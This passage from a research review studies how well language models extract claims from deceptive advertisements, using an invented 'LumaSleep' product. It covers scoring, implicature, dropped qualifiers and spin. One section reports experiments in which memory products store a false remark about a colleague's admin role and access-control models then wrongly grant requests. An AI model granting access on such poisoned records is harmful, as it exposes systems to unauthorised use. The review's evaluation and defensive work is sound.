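Dwivedi and Soni recommend approximate matching for ordinary listings. Of the 3,172 answers that failed the exact test, 737 (23.2%) passed the approximate one, and all 50 that they checked by hand were correct in meaning. Their method compares the model's answer with every stretch of the reference of the same length, counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and accepts a similarity of at least 80 out of 100. It correctly accepts "Queen size" for "Queen", but it also accepts "Purple and silver" for "Purple", which is more doubtful.

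This method is a poor fit for deceptive wording, where a few characters can change the claim. By its formula, "50% faster" scores 100 against "up to 50% faster", and "relieves joint pain" scores 89 against "helps relieve joint pain", so both would pass. "Clinically proven" scores 71 against "clinically tested" and fails, but it would pass if the threshold were 70.

Exact matching has the opposite fault, since it rejects "65-Inch" for "65 inches". It remains common, and *VAREX* uses it as the main measure after standardising the format of the answers. It is better to give each field its own rule, as Ferguson and Pennington (2026) do in *ExtractBench*, a set of 35 documents with 12,867 fields. Their rules can require an exact match for an identifier, allow a margin of error for a quantity and accept a different wording of a name. *ExtractBench* also distinguishes omitted values from invented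 ones. For advertisements, the rules could accept any format for a number but require the record to keep the qualifier, the billing period and the comparator.

### Paired tests and contrast sets

To separate the effect of deception from the extractor's ordinary errors, a paired test compares two texts with the same underlying facts. The plain version of LumaSleep's price might read "£9 for the first month, then £24 a month for 11 months". The simplest measure of robustness is the fall in F1 between the two versions:

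$$\Delta F_1 = F_1^{\text{plain}} - F_1^{\text{deceptive}}$$

If the extractor got all nine fields right on a plain version of the advertisement, its score would fall by 0.85 under strict scoring and by 0.54 under string matching, so string matching would miss more than a third of the drop.

Each version of an advertisement needs its own answer key. If the deceptive version leaves out the comparator, the correct entry is "not stated", even though the plain version names one. Scoring both versions against the plain version's key would penalise a model for not guessing.

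An average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) instead counts "flips", where a model answers the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. Its 677 pairs of school maths problems differ only in names or number formats, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". Counting flips for each field of an advertisement shows which fields the model gets wrong because of the wording.

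Paired tests resemble the invariance tests that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Beyond Accuracy*, in which a change to the text should not change the answer. When they swapped place names in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial tool for detecting positive or negative opinions changed its answer in 20.8% of cases. They also used tests in which the answer may change in only one direction. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" should never make a tweet's rating more positive, but it did so in 34.6% of cases with Google's tool. The systems they tested date from 2019, but the method still applies. For example, adding "up to" to an advertising claim should never make the recorded effect larger.

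A model could pass many invariance tests by being insensitive to wording. If it wrote "clinically tested" for every supplement, it would look robust on LumaSleep but be wrong about a product with real proof. To detect this failure, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend building contrast sets by making small edits to a test item that usually change the correct answer. For an advertisement, an edit could replace "tested" with "proven". A model is consistent on an item only if it gets every version in the set right. On the ten datasets they edited, performance fell by as much as 25%.

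Gardner and colleagues want experts to write the edits, because a program that could write them reliably would already need to be good at the task. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edits in 90 minutes and checked a tenth of them by hand. A small model's accuracy fell from 89.0% on the original items to 83.2% on the edited ones. Generated advertisements would need closer checking, since a generator that accidentally dropped "up to" would make the answer key wrong.

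### Which errors favour the advertiser?

Difficult text lowers F1 whether or not it is deceptive. Deception should also change the direction of the errors. A directional error is one that favours the advertiser, and a natural measure is its share of all errors:

$$D = \frac{\text{errors that favour the advertiser}}{\text{all errors}}$$

The naive LumaSleep record has three wrong entries and five omissions, for a total of eight errors. Seven clearly help the seller, including the omission of the £24 and the 12-month term. The eighth, the omission of the "No. 1" claim, is harder to classify because it hides the claim's lack of support but also deprives LumaSleep of a boast. Counting that error as neutral gives $D = 7/8$, or about 0.88. Annotators would need written rules for such cases, and they should judge the direction of each error without knowing which version of the text produced it.

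$D$ is hard to interpret without the plain version for comparison, because a model may favour sellers even when the text is honest. Suppose 8 of a system's 20 errors on plain advertisements favoured the seller, and 35 of its 50 errors on the deceptive versions did. $D$ would rise from 0.40 to 0.70, and 27 of the 30 additional errors would favour the seller. If the wording were merely confusing, the number of errors would rise but $D$ should stay roughly the same. A third version of each advertisement, equally long and awkward but not misleading, would test whether confusion alone explains the rise in $D$.

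Precision, recall, F1, partial credit, flips and contrast consistency are established measures. Comparing scores before and after a change to the text is also standard, but applying this comparison to matched plain and deceptive advertisements is a proposal. $D$ is new and has no agreed benchmark, so for now a value of 0.70 can be judged high or low only against the same system's result on plain text.

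Good results on all of these measures would not prove that a system is robust. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is right in general, because nobody can write every possible variation. An extractor that handles "up to" correctly in a thousand advertisements may still record "from £9" as a price of £9.

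## Do models keep what an advertisement says apart from what it suggests?

Separate fields for asserted and implied claims are useful only if models can tell the two apart. A model might enter "improves sleep" among LumaSleep's asserted claims, although the seller only hinted at it. Or it might omit the implied claim, so that a regulator would see a clinical test and an "up to" figure but not the impression they create. Telling a model to infer less should reduce the first error but will probably increase the second.

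Most of the evidence comes from invented sentences and everyday conversations. It shows what models can infer, but it is weaker evidence of how they handle sales copy.

### From IMPPRES to current models

*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMPPRES, an early test set of about 25,500 sentence pairs generated from templates. One typical pair is "Jo ate some of the cake" and "Jo didn't eat all of the cake". The first sentence suggests the second in conversation but doesn't logically require it, since anyone who ate all of the cake also ate some. Pairs like this have two acceptable labels, one logical and one pragmatic, so the test shows which reading a model follows.

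On pairs with "some" and "all", 55% of the answers from BERT, a Google model from 2018, fitted the pragmatic reading, 36% the logical one and 9% neither. On other scales, it seemed to treat words of different strength, such as "good" and "excellent", as synonyms. An extractor with that weakness might record "tested" and "proven" as the same thing. BERT handled only some presuppositions well. It always inferred from a sentence about "Jo's cat" that Jo has a cat, but it almost never concluded from "both flowers that bloomed" that exactly two had bloomed.

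Models have improved since then, though unevenly. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, compared models up to GPT-5.4 with people on 271 implicatures. The scores are the share of implicatures recognised:

| Source of the implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" suggesting "not all" | 1.00 | 1.00 (Gemma 3 27B) |
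| Unstated causes in news articles | 0.90 | 0.94 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Invented conversations | 0.91 | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Real telephone conversations | 0.78 | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

In one of the telephone conversations, a speaker mentions how close the house is to the golf course, suggesting that the family plays golf near home. Llama 3.3 was the only leading model in the comparison to do better than chance on items like this. "Clinically tested" is more like the golf remark than like "some", because readers infer the test's result by asking why the seller mentioned the test.

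The perfect score on "some" is also less impressive than it looks, because two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, got every one of those items right without seeing the original sentences. They found the implied statements plausible. A model could likewise reach "clinically proven" because it sounds plausible, as people in Murphy and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

### More reasoning changes which inferences models draw

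Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often control how much. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied the amount of reasoning while keeping each model otherwise the same. They gave the models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether they would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys play.

Full reasoning made most models more literal. In Qwen3-32B, the share of answers that took "some" to mean "not all" fell by 51 percentage points. Of 40 open models, 30 became reliably more literal about "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 shifted by about 20 points on each word. However, reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally, and the direction of the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the answer format.

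Kou and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" in 36% of cases. This rose to 52% after the first 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1% at the end. The reasoning seemed to start with the everyday reading and then drop it as logically unwarranted.

But reasoning helped with other inferences. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 22 points on presuppositions and by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, such as "I could do with a stiff drink" in reply to an invitation.

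In advertising, more reasoning could make some models miss an inference that protects buyers and draw one that helps the seller. The first is the step from "some" to "not all", which weakens a claim. If LumaSleep said that "some users fell asleep faster", a reader who took that step would expect less of the product. The second is the step from "clinically tested" to "it passed", which strengthens a claim and depends on context in the same way as an indirect answer. However, larger Qwen3 models became slightly more likely, by 4 to 7 points, to infer that a weaker word such as "good" rules out a stronger one such as "excellent", which could favour the suspicious reading of "tested" as "not proven". None of these experiments involved selling, so the net effect on advertisements is unknown.

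### Implied, stated or withdrawn

An extractor has to recognise an implied claim and also label it as implied. Havaldar and colleagues tested this by asking models to label each statement in their dataset as explicit, implied, neutral or contradicted. With eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 75% of all labels right but only 65% of those for implied statements. Gemini-Pro scored 77% and 63%, but Claude 3 Sonnet did better on implied statements (74%) than overall (69%).

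These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Fine-tuning already helped a lot. T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, reached 92% overall and 89% on implied statements after training on the dataset. People agreed with the implied labels 94% of the time.

The skill didn't transfer fully to new kinds of text. A version trained only on conversations scored 97% on conversations but 70% on descriptions of social situations. A model would probably need training on labelled advertisements to do this well. The accuracy figures don't show which label the models chose when they missed an implied claim. Labelling the claim "explicit" would turn a suggestion into an assertion, while labelling it "neutral" would lose the suggestion, so a test on advertisements should count these errors separately.

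An advertisement's small print may cancel what its headline suggests, as LumaSleep's footnote does for its £9 price. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested something similar by following each implicature with a remark that cancelled or weakened it. On the telephone conversations, the best model both recognised the implicature and became less confident in it after the remark in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. Some of that gap comes from cases where the model didn't recognise the implicature at all.

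GPT-5.4 kept its original judgment in 96% of cases when the next remark was irrelevant, but correctly changed it in only 32% of cases when the remark cancelled the implication. Even an explicit denial of the implication didn't always lower a model's confidence in it. A model may therefore read a footnote that corrects a headline and still record what the headline implied.

### How qualifiers disappear

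A model can also turn a weak claim into a strong one by leaving out a few words. Much of the evidence comes from summarising, which, like extraction, involves deciding what to drop. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect errors in summaries, treats omitted qualifiers as a separate type of error, as when "may acquire" becomes "will acquire". It also describes summaries that merge neighbouring claims. Merging LumaSleep's claims could produce "clinically tested to work up to 50% faster", although the advertisement never says that the trial established the figure.

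*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for three changes that broaden a finding: dropping a quantity or a limit on who the finding applies to, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. A model could make any of these changes to LumaSleep's footnote. For example, "In a pilot study, 24 adults fell asleep faster" could become "LumaSleep helps people fall asleep faster", which sounds like an established fact about everyone.

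Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. ChatGPT-4o produced one in 65 of its summaries, and in 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Rates rose by 26 to 73 percentage points over the original texts for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For full articles, model summaries were nearly five times as likely as summaries by human experts to contain broad conclusions. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. Still, a general request for accuracy doesn't seem to reliably prevent such conclusions.

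How formally a qualifier is worded may affect whether it is kept when text is shortened. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational expressions of uncertainty and left formal ones relatively more prominent. A conversational advertisement might therefore lose more of its qualifiers than a formal one.

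Summarising can also make a text less favourable to the seller. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Three of them changed the tone of 14.5% to 16% of the reviews, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, changed 34.5%. The most common change was from positive to neutral. If advertisements lose enthusiasm in the same way, puffery may do little damage to the extracted record. But a neutral tone doesn't restore a missing condition, and "50% faster" may look more like a measurement without the enthusiastic language around it.

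On average, the summaries also resembled the beginning of a review more closely than the middle or end. The difference was small, but it matters for advertisements that open with a headline and put the conditions last.

### Short fields and standalone facts

Extraction may drop qualifiers even more often than summarising does. A summary can put a condition in the sentence after the claim, but a system that splits text into separate facts has to repeat the condition in every fact that depends on it.

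In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often extracted facts are incomplete. They took 451 facts that SAFE, an existing extraction system, had produced from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. SAFE rewrites each fact so that it can be checked on its own. Four annotators found that 12.68% of the facts, or about 57, were incomplete. Of these, 51% omitted a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference and 6% lacked a comparator.

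One source text predicted that gold could lose 20–50% of its price or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE kept the predicted fall but dropped the condition. If it did the same to the LumaSleep advertisement, it would keep "£9 a month" and drop the 12-month plan.

One in eight facts was incomplete. The original texts were not written to sell a product, so this rate is an estimate of how often extraction loses information when the text isn't meant to mislead. Only about three facts left out what something was being compared with, but advertisements make far more comparisons than the average chatbot answer, so the share of such facts could be much higher for advertisements.

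Models have trouble spotting missing context afterwards. When Liu and colleagues asked single models to find incomplete and missing facts, the models' agreement with the human annotators was low, with an average kappa of 0.33. Pooling the warnings from three models caught 89% of the incomplete facts but also produced more false alarms.

Short fields also make the loss more likely, because even a model that understands a qualifier may have nowhere to write it. A list of permitted benefits may include "faster sleep" but nothing weaker, and a price field has no obvious place for a second price that starts a month later. None of these studies compared a short field with a longer one on the same text, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the field and how much from the model.

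### When another model relies on the record

A missing qualifier does more harm if another program acts on the record. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied this with memory products, which extract facts from conversations and store them for AI agents to use later. The experiments concern access to computer systems, but memory products do much the same job as an extractor reading an advertisement.

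In the main test, a user mentions in passing that a colleague, Alice, has become an administrator, when in fact she is only allowed to view files. In all ten trials, two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, stored the remark as fact without recording who said it. A comparison system that stored each message word for word never did this. In one example, the remark appeared among chatter about a broken coffee machine, and mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

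Kwon describes these remarks as hedged, but the wordings listed in the paper contain no "probably" or "reportedly". The score measured whether the stored version had lost its attribution. The test therefore shows that the products remove a remark's source and casual setting, which is weaker than showing that they delete qualifiers.

A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did include real hedges. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact in 12 trials, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11. It kept the original message alongside the new fact. Advertisements contain both kinds of wording, and "experts say" is closer to "rumor has it".

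Kwon then gave statements about Alice directly to five models that controlled access. The table shows the share of all requests that each model wrongly granted:

| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Attributed to a user | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
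| Attributed to an official system | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The repeated 0.81 reflects the mix of requests, since the models granted everything an administrator could do and refused only what required an owner. The confidence of the wording affected their decisions, but the source of the claim hardly did, except for Haiku. A false claim that lowered Alice's access had the opposite effect, so the models weren't simply inclined to grant requests.

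The word "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. Sonnet mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of the 19 explanations that Kwon examined, but it granted the requests anyway. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned it. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests on average across three hearsay wordings, so this weakness may be shrinking.

Adding a label to a confident record was less reliable than wording the claim tentatively. An "unverified" tag on mem0's records reduced the share of requests wrongly granted from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. When the record was correct, Haiku gave no decision on 74% of requests with the same tag, while the tag had no effect on Qwen. A direct instruction to distrust the record stopped the wrong grants, but only because the models no longer made any decisions, even when the record was right. For a product catalogue,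 this suggests that storing "up to 50% faster" is safer than storing "50% faster" with a low-confidence flag. Kwon also found that instructing the extractor to keep hedges helped.

Facts can also go out of date without anyone lying. When Alice had lost her administrator role but the conversation never mentioned it, both products kept the old fact, and Sonnet wrongly granted about 70% of requests. A catalogue could likewise keep LumaSleep's £9 offer after the seller withdrew it.

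Kwon designed these small, artificial scenarios so that the decision depended on a single stored claim. In a second task, approving expenses against a budget, the models again ignored sources, but "probably" and "rumor has it" had less effect. A model choosing a supplement would usually have other information, such as reviews or rival products, and might rely less on any one record.

To test whether other information helps, Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory with Alice's real access level, and all three then made every decision correctly. The directory was accurate by design, so the result shows that models can use a good second source but leaves open whether they can recognise a bad one. The checkout page might serve as a second source for LumaSleep's price, but to check its effect on sleep the model would need the trial itself, since another page from the same seller would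 add little.

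## How much accuracy do extraction models lose on text written to mislead them?

Nobody appears to have measured how much accuracy models lose on deceptive advertisements. No published benchmark seems to pair a plain and a deceptive version of the same advertisement and score the records that models extract from each. In the closest extraction tests on other texts, adding false or contradictory statements lowered models' scores by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points on the affected texts. The misleading words in those tests were not chosen by a seller, so the loss for advertisements could be higher or lower.

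### The missing benchmark

Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-making* that to judge whether a drug advertisement is credible, a model must extract the drugs, laboratories and quality claims without being affected by deception. Such a benchmark would test this ability. They reviewed methods that might help but ran no experiment.

The closest test on advertising text is *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026), in which small language models had to find the advertised entities in chatbot answers that contained advertisements. They found more when the advertisement was overt than when it was covert, and more when it appealed to emotion than to reason. A product page such as LumaSleep's names its product openly, so covert mentions are a minor problem there. The study also didn't compare plain and deceptive versions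 of the same facts, so it can't show how much accuracy models lose to deception. Experiments with false brands planted in web pages are closer to real deception, but they measure a model's recommendations rather than the records it extracts.

### The same trial in more flattering words

The best paired test of slanted wording comes from medicine. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used published summaries of 30 cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main outcomes. The summaries contained "spin", meaning that they overstated the benefit. Earlier researchers had rewritten each one without spin, keeping its length within 25 words of the original.

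Yun and colleagues asked 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the ratings by 3.38 points on average. Every model was more susceptible to it than the clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier study, whose ratings rose by only 0.71 points.

LumaSleep's "clinically tested" similarly makes an unimpressive trial sound like a success. But a higher rating doesn't mean that a model would extract the wrong facts. In one pair, the version with spin reports that an added procedure detected more disease in women with mildly abnormal test results (14.4% against 11.4%). The plain version reports no significant difference among all the women. GPT-4o-mini rated the first version 7 and the second 3. A model could copy the figures from both versions correctly and still give those ratings, because the texts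 report different results. An extractor faces the same problem when an advertiser mentions only the favourable part of a study.

Spin also remained when models rewrote the summaries in simple language, a task closer to extraction. Three models, and no people, rated the simplified texts. Those based on summaries with spin scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher for benefit, depending on the rater.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers make the plain version. When Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the spin from 150 summaries in other medical fields, the average difference in ratings was only 1.99 points. A benchmark for advertisements would have the same problem, because a rewrite that leaves some of the deception in the plain text makes the measured loss smaller.

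### Names survive rewording better than claims do

Extracting the name of a product is easier to do reliably than judging its benefits. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made small changes to Wikipedia sentences and asked models to find the people, organisations, products and other entities in them. GPT-4o wrote the changes, about 100 sentences for each type, and human annotators checked them and corrected the answer key where necessary. The score for each type of change is

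$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i - o_i|$$

where $o_i$ is the model's F1 on original sentence $i$ and $m_i$ is its F1 on the changed version. $U$ counts improvements as well as losses. If a model went from right to wrong on 5 of 100 sentences and from wrong to right on 5 others, $U$ would be 10 although average accuracy hadn't changed. It is therefore an upper limit on the loss.

Some of the changes resemble advertising devices:

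| Change | Similar device | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an evaluative word | Puffery | 3.2 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Replacing a word with a synonym, idiom or broader term | Vague terms | 6.5 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| Changing capital letters | Unusual brand spellings | 11.3 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

Swapping in names from regions that are probably rare in training data produced the highest scores, between 22 and 29 for every model. Most of the effect was improvement, since the models usually identified the new names more easily. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before answering, scored between 8.2 and 15.2 on every other type of change, which looks more like general instability than sensitivity to particular wording.

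These scores probably understate the danger for advertisements, because deceptive wording rarely alters a name. The brand is LumaSleep whether the product is "clinically tested" or "clinically proven". Otmakhova and colleagues found that negation, which in their tests included partial forms such as "seldom", had little effect on finding entities but was the most disruptive change on maths problems, where the answer depends on the whole statement (average $U$ of 12.8). A qualifier such as "up to" also changes the whole claim without changing any names, so a test that scores only entities would not detect the loss of qualifiers.

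### Two values for one field

An advertisement may contain two values that could fill the same field, such as LumaSleep's £9 and £24. In *EAVE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a listing with red shoes in the title and blue ones in the description. They tested the effect of such noise on Amazon listings from MAVE. With probability $p$, they added up to five randomly chosen values from the same product category to the description. With the same probability, they added a paragraph containing up to five more. They left the correct answers unchanged.

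| Training data | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean listings | 97.27 | 95.36 | 93.57 | 90.39 |
| Noisy listings | 96.96 | 97.10 | 96.99 | 97.25 |

The model trained on clean listings lost 6.9 points at the highest noise level, probably in F1, though the paper doesn't name the metric. That average includes listings that received no noise. If the two additions were made independently, each with probability $p$, then $1-(1-p)^2$ of the listings received at least one, which is 64% at the highest level, where $p$ is 0.4. Dividing the loss by that share gives about 11 points per affected listing, and the same calculation gives about 10 at the lower noise levels.

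A seller could lower accuracy more with less text by choosing one plausible, flattering value, because many of the random values would have belonged to a different attribute or made no sense for the product.

The high starting score is also unusual. Yang and colleagues' small model learned from millions of MAVE labels, while none of the 2026 models that Sonthalia and colleagues tested without examples scored above 0.51 on the same collection. Some of the gap may exist because the small model learned the patterns in MAVE's labels, including their mistakes. Dwivedi and Soni knew of no earlier study that had rigorously checked those labels against modern models' answers.

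### False statements and vague evidence

Jin and Shin (2026), in *ARBITRA*, studied a more deliberate kind of manipulation in reports on cyberattacks. The extractor's task is to list the techniques the attackers used, with labels from a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. Jin and Shin used a language model to help produce three altered versions of 31 reports. The first added analyst-style sentences that attributed techniques to the attackers that weren't in the answer key. The second mixed in sentences from unrelated reports. The third described the real techniques in vaguer words, without the telltale terms and tool names. The table compares GPT-5.5 with Jin and Shin's own system, ARBITRA.

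| Version of the reports | GPT-5.5 precision | GPT-5.5 recall | ARBITRA precision | ARBITRA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.335 | 0.561 | 0.722 | 0.635 |
| False statements added | 0.266 | 0.512 | 0.662 | 0.576 |
| Other reports mixed in | 0.278 | 0.504 | 0.657 | 0.551 |
| Evidence in vaguer words | 0.320 | 0.511 | 0.696 | 0.545 |

The false statements, which resemble outright lies in an advertisement, lowered GPT-5.5's precision by 6.9 points. However, under the answer key, recording what an added sentence says counts as an error, whereas a record of an advertisement's claims should include its lies. Some of the errors that matter to a security analyst would therefore be correct extractions for a shop recording those claims.

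Putting several companies' products on one page, or advertising capsules as "compatible with Brewmont", is like mixing in other reports because the extractor has to decide which details belong to which subject. This should be easier in advertisements, which are much shorter than security reports, but a seller can place a famous brand right next to its own.

The vaguer wording, which resembles weak verbs and euphemisms, lowered GPT-5.5's recall by 5 points and hardly affected its precision. Jin and Shin made evidence vaguer throughout the reports, whereas an advertiser would do this only to unfavourable facts. If LumaSleep called the £9 an "introductory rate" and never clearly stated the later price, average recall over all fields might barely change, but the loss would be in the later price, the field that matters most to buyers.

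The low starting scores are another reason for caution. About two-thirds of the techniques that GPT-5.5 listed for the original reports were wrong, partly because many techniques in the catalogue differ only in the attacker's intent. Reading a price is much easier, so accuracy would start higher and could fall further.

### Words that match the question

Sellers can fill a page with the words that buyers and their extraction software are likely to look for. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested how such words affect nine models. The models rated how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (contains the exact answer). Some passages were 100 random words with the query inserted among them.

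With a short, basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top rating to about 26% of these nonsense passages. Longer prompts reduced the error, and GPT-4o made it much less often. Real but irrelevant passages misled all the models more than nonsense did, although GPT-4 with the basic prompt mostly rated them 1 ("related"). Adding a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer misled the models less than adding the query itself. Most of the larger models still gave the nonsense passages a 0.

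An equivalent product listing might say that a phone case "fits inside any waterproof pouch". If the schema has a "waterproof" field, the matching word may lead the model to enter "yes". The 26% is a poor guide to how often that would happen, because these models only had to choose a number, while an extractor has to supply a value and can be required by the prompt to quote the supporting words. Open-ended fields such as "battery life" are also harder to fill from a matching word alone than yes-or-no fields.

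The basic prompt agreed well with human judges, the usual measure, even though it was the easiest to fool. Likewise, a high F1 on honest listings may be weak evidence of how well an extractor handles dishonest ones.

### What reduced the losses

In Yang and colleagues' test, training on noisy listings almost eliminated the loss and lowered the score on clean listings by only 0.3 points. But the same random process created the noise in training and in the test, so the model could learn to recognise it. Advertisers don't follow a fixed procedure and can change their wording once a filter catches it. Yang and colleagues also suggested returning "UNKNOWN" when the extracted values conflict, but they didn't test this. For LumaSleep's price, "UNKNOWN" would be safer than £9 but less useful than recording both prices with their conditions.

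ARBITRA tries to filter out unsupported entries by having models argue about them. Three fine-tuned models read the whole report and propose techniques. One has to quote exact words as evidence, another has to rule out a similar technique, and the third reconstructs the attack step by step. The system accepts any technique that all three propose. For each of the others, the models write arguments for and against, and a fourth model scores the arguments. The claim that the technique is present starts with a score of 0.5, which the arguments raise or lower according to their strength. The system accepts the claim if its final score is above 0.5.

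A model can also argue against another argument. In one case, a model wrongly argued that a report contained no evidence for a technique. Another model cited the evidence in reply, and the technique's final score was 0.912. With LumaSleep, one model might defend "50% faster" as the size of the effect, and another could object that the advertisement says "up to".

Jin and Shin conclude that ARBITRA is about twice as robust as GPT-5.5, because its precision fell by an average of 7.0% of its original value, compared with 14.0% for GPT-5.5. In percentage points, however, ARBITRA lost about as much precision as GPT-5.5 (5.0 against 4.7) and more recall (7.8 against 5.2). ARBITRA was still more accurate on every altered version because it was much more accurate on the original text.

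Much of that lead comes from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a single GPT-4o-mini raised its precision on the original reports from 0.317 to 0.676. The full arguing procedure with untuned models reached only 0.348. The arguments also helped the fine-tuned models, whose F1 was 0.649 with them and 0.540 when GPT-4o-mini alone judged the disputed techniques. On a second dataset, where more than half of the hacker groups to be identified were absent from the training data, GPT-5.5 had a higher F1 than ARBITRA (0.603 against 0.516). Advertisements constantly introduce new brands, so an extractor trained on past advertisements might have the same weakness.

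Yun and colleagues tried a remedy that needs far fewer resources. When they asked the models to decide whether a summary contained spin before rating the treatment, the average effect of spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the models the correct answer lowered it only to 1.94. Asking first also helped on the larger set of summaries, but less. A general alert may not be enough, since Otmakhova and colleagues found no consistent gain from telling GPT-5 that someone had changed a sentence and how they had changed it. Most of the changes weren't deceptive, though, so the model had little to correct.

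### Errors that begin before the model reads the text

A record can also be wrong because the model did not receive what a human reader sees. Assistants usually read office documents through a parser, a program that converts the file into text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) found that this text can differ from what the document displays. Li tested eight chat assistants and coding agents on files that looked normal to a person but reached the model in a different form. The files contained no planted instructions, but each system gave a misleading answer in at least one scenario.

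A model that understood every word it received would still make these errors, because the wording doesn't cause them. Li therefore proposes a better parser, which reconstructs what a person would see before passing the text to the model.

The extracted record would contain the same wrong price whether a parser dropped LumaSleep's footnote or the model received the footnote and ignored it. A test of deceptive wording should therefore save the exact text that reached the model, and count a missing 12-month plan as a model error only if that text mentioned the plan.

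## Do models allow for the advertiser's motives?

LumaSleep's maker profits from every sale, so a sensible reader gives the company's praise less weight than the same words from a doctor with nothing to gain. Psychologists use the term "motivational vigilance" for discounting what a speaker says according to the speaker's intentions and incentives. An extractor without this vigilance might be more likely to change "clinically tested" to "clinically proven".

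Some models show this kind of vigilance in short, simple scenarios. On real sponsored messages, the 2024 models tested showed very little, and 2026 models often follow bad advice even though they can identify it as bad. None of these experiments measured information extraction directly.

### How a rational listener discounts a recommendation

*A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* introduced a mathematical account of this reasoning, and *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested such a model on 1,181 American adults. It assumes that a speaker weighs two people's interests. If the listener takes action $a$, the listener gains $R_L(a)$ and the speaker gains $R_S(a)$. The speaker prefers actions with a high joint reward:

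$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

The benevolence parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener infers whether the product is good by comparing how likely this speaker would be to recommend it if it were good and if it weren't.

Suppose that a podcaster recommends LumaSleep over a rival brand. Exactly one of the two suits the listener, with equal odds. The right product is worth 1 to the listener and the wrong one 0. LumaSleep pays a commission worth 1 to the podcaster, who cares equally about both parties ($\lambda = 0.5$). If LumaSleep is the better product, recommending it has a joint reward of 1 and recommending the rival has 0. If the rival is better, both recommendations have a joint reward of 0.5. The model assumes that speakers usually, but not always, choose the higher reward:

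$$P(\text{recommend LumaSleep}) = \frac{e^{\beta R_{\text{joint}}(\text{LumaSleep})}}{e^{\beta R_{\text{joint}}(\text{LumaSleep})} + e^{\beta R_{\text{joint}}(\text{rival})}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the better-paying option. With $\beta = 4$, the podcaster recommends LumaSleep 98% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it isn't. A listener who hears the recommendation should therefore put the chance that LumaSleep is better at $0.98/(0.98+0.50)$, or 66%. The same calculation gives these results for other speakers:

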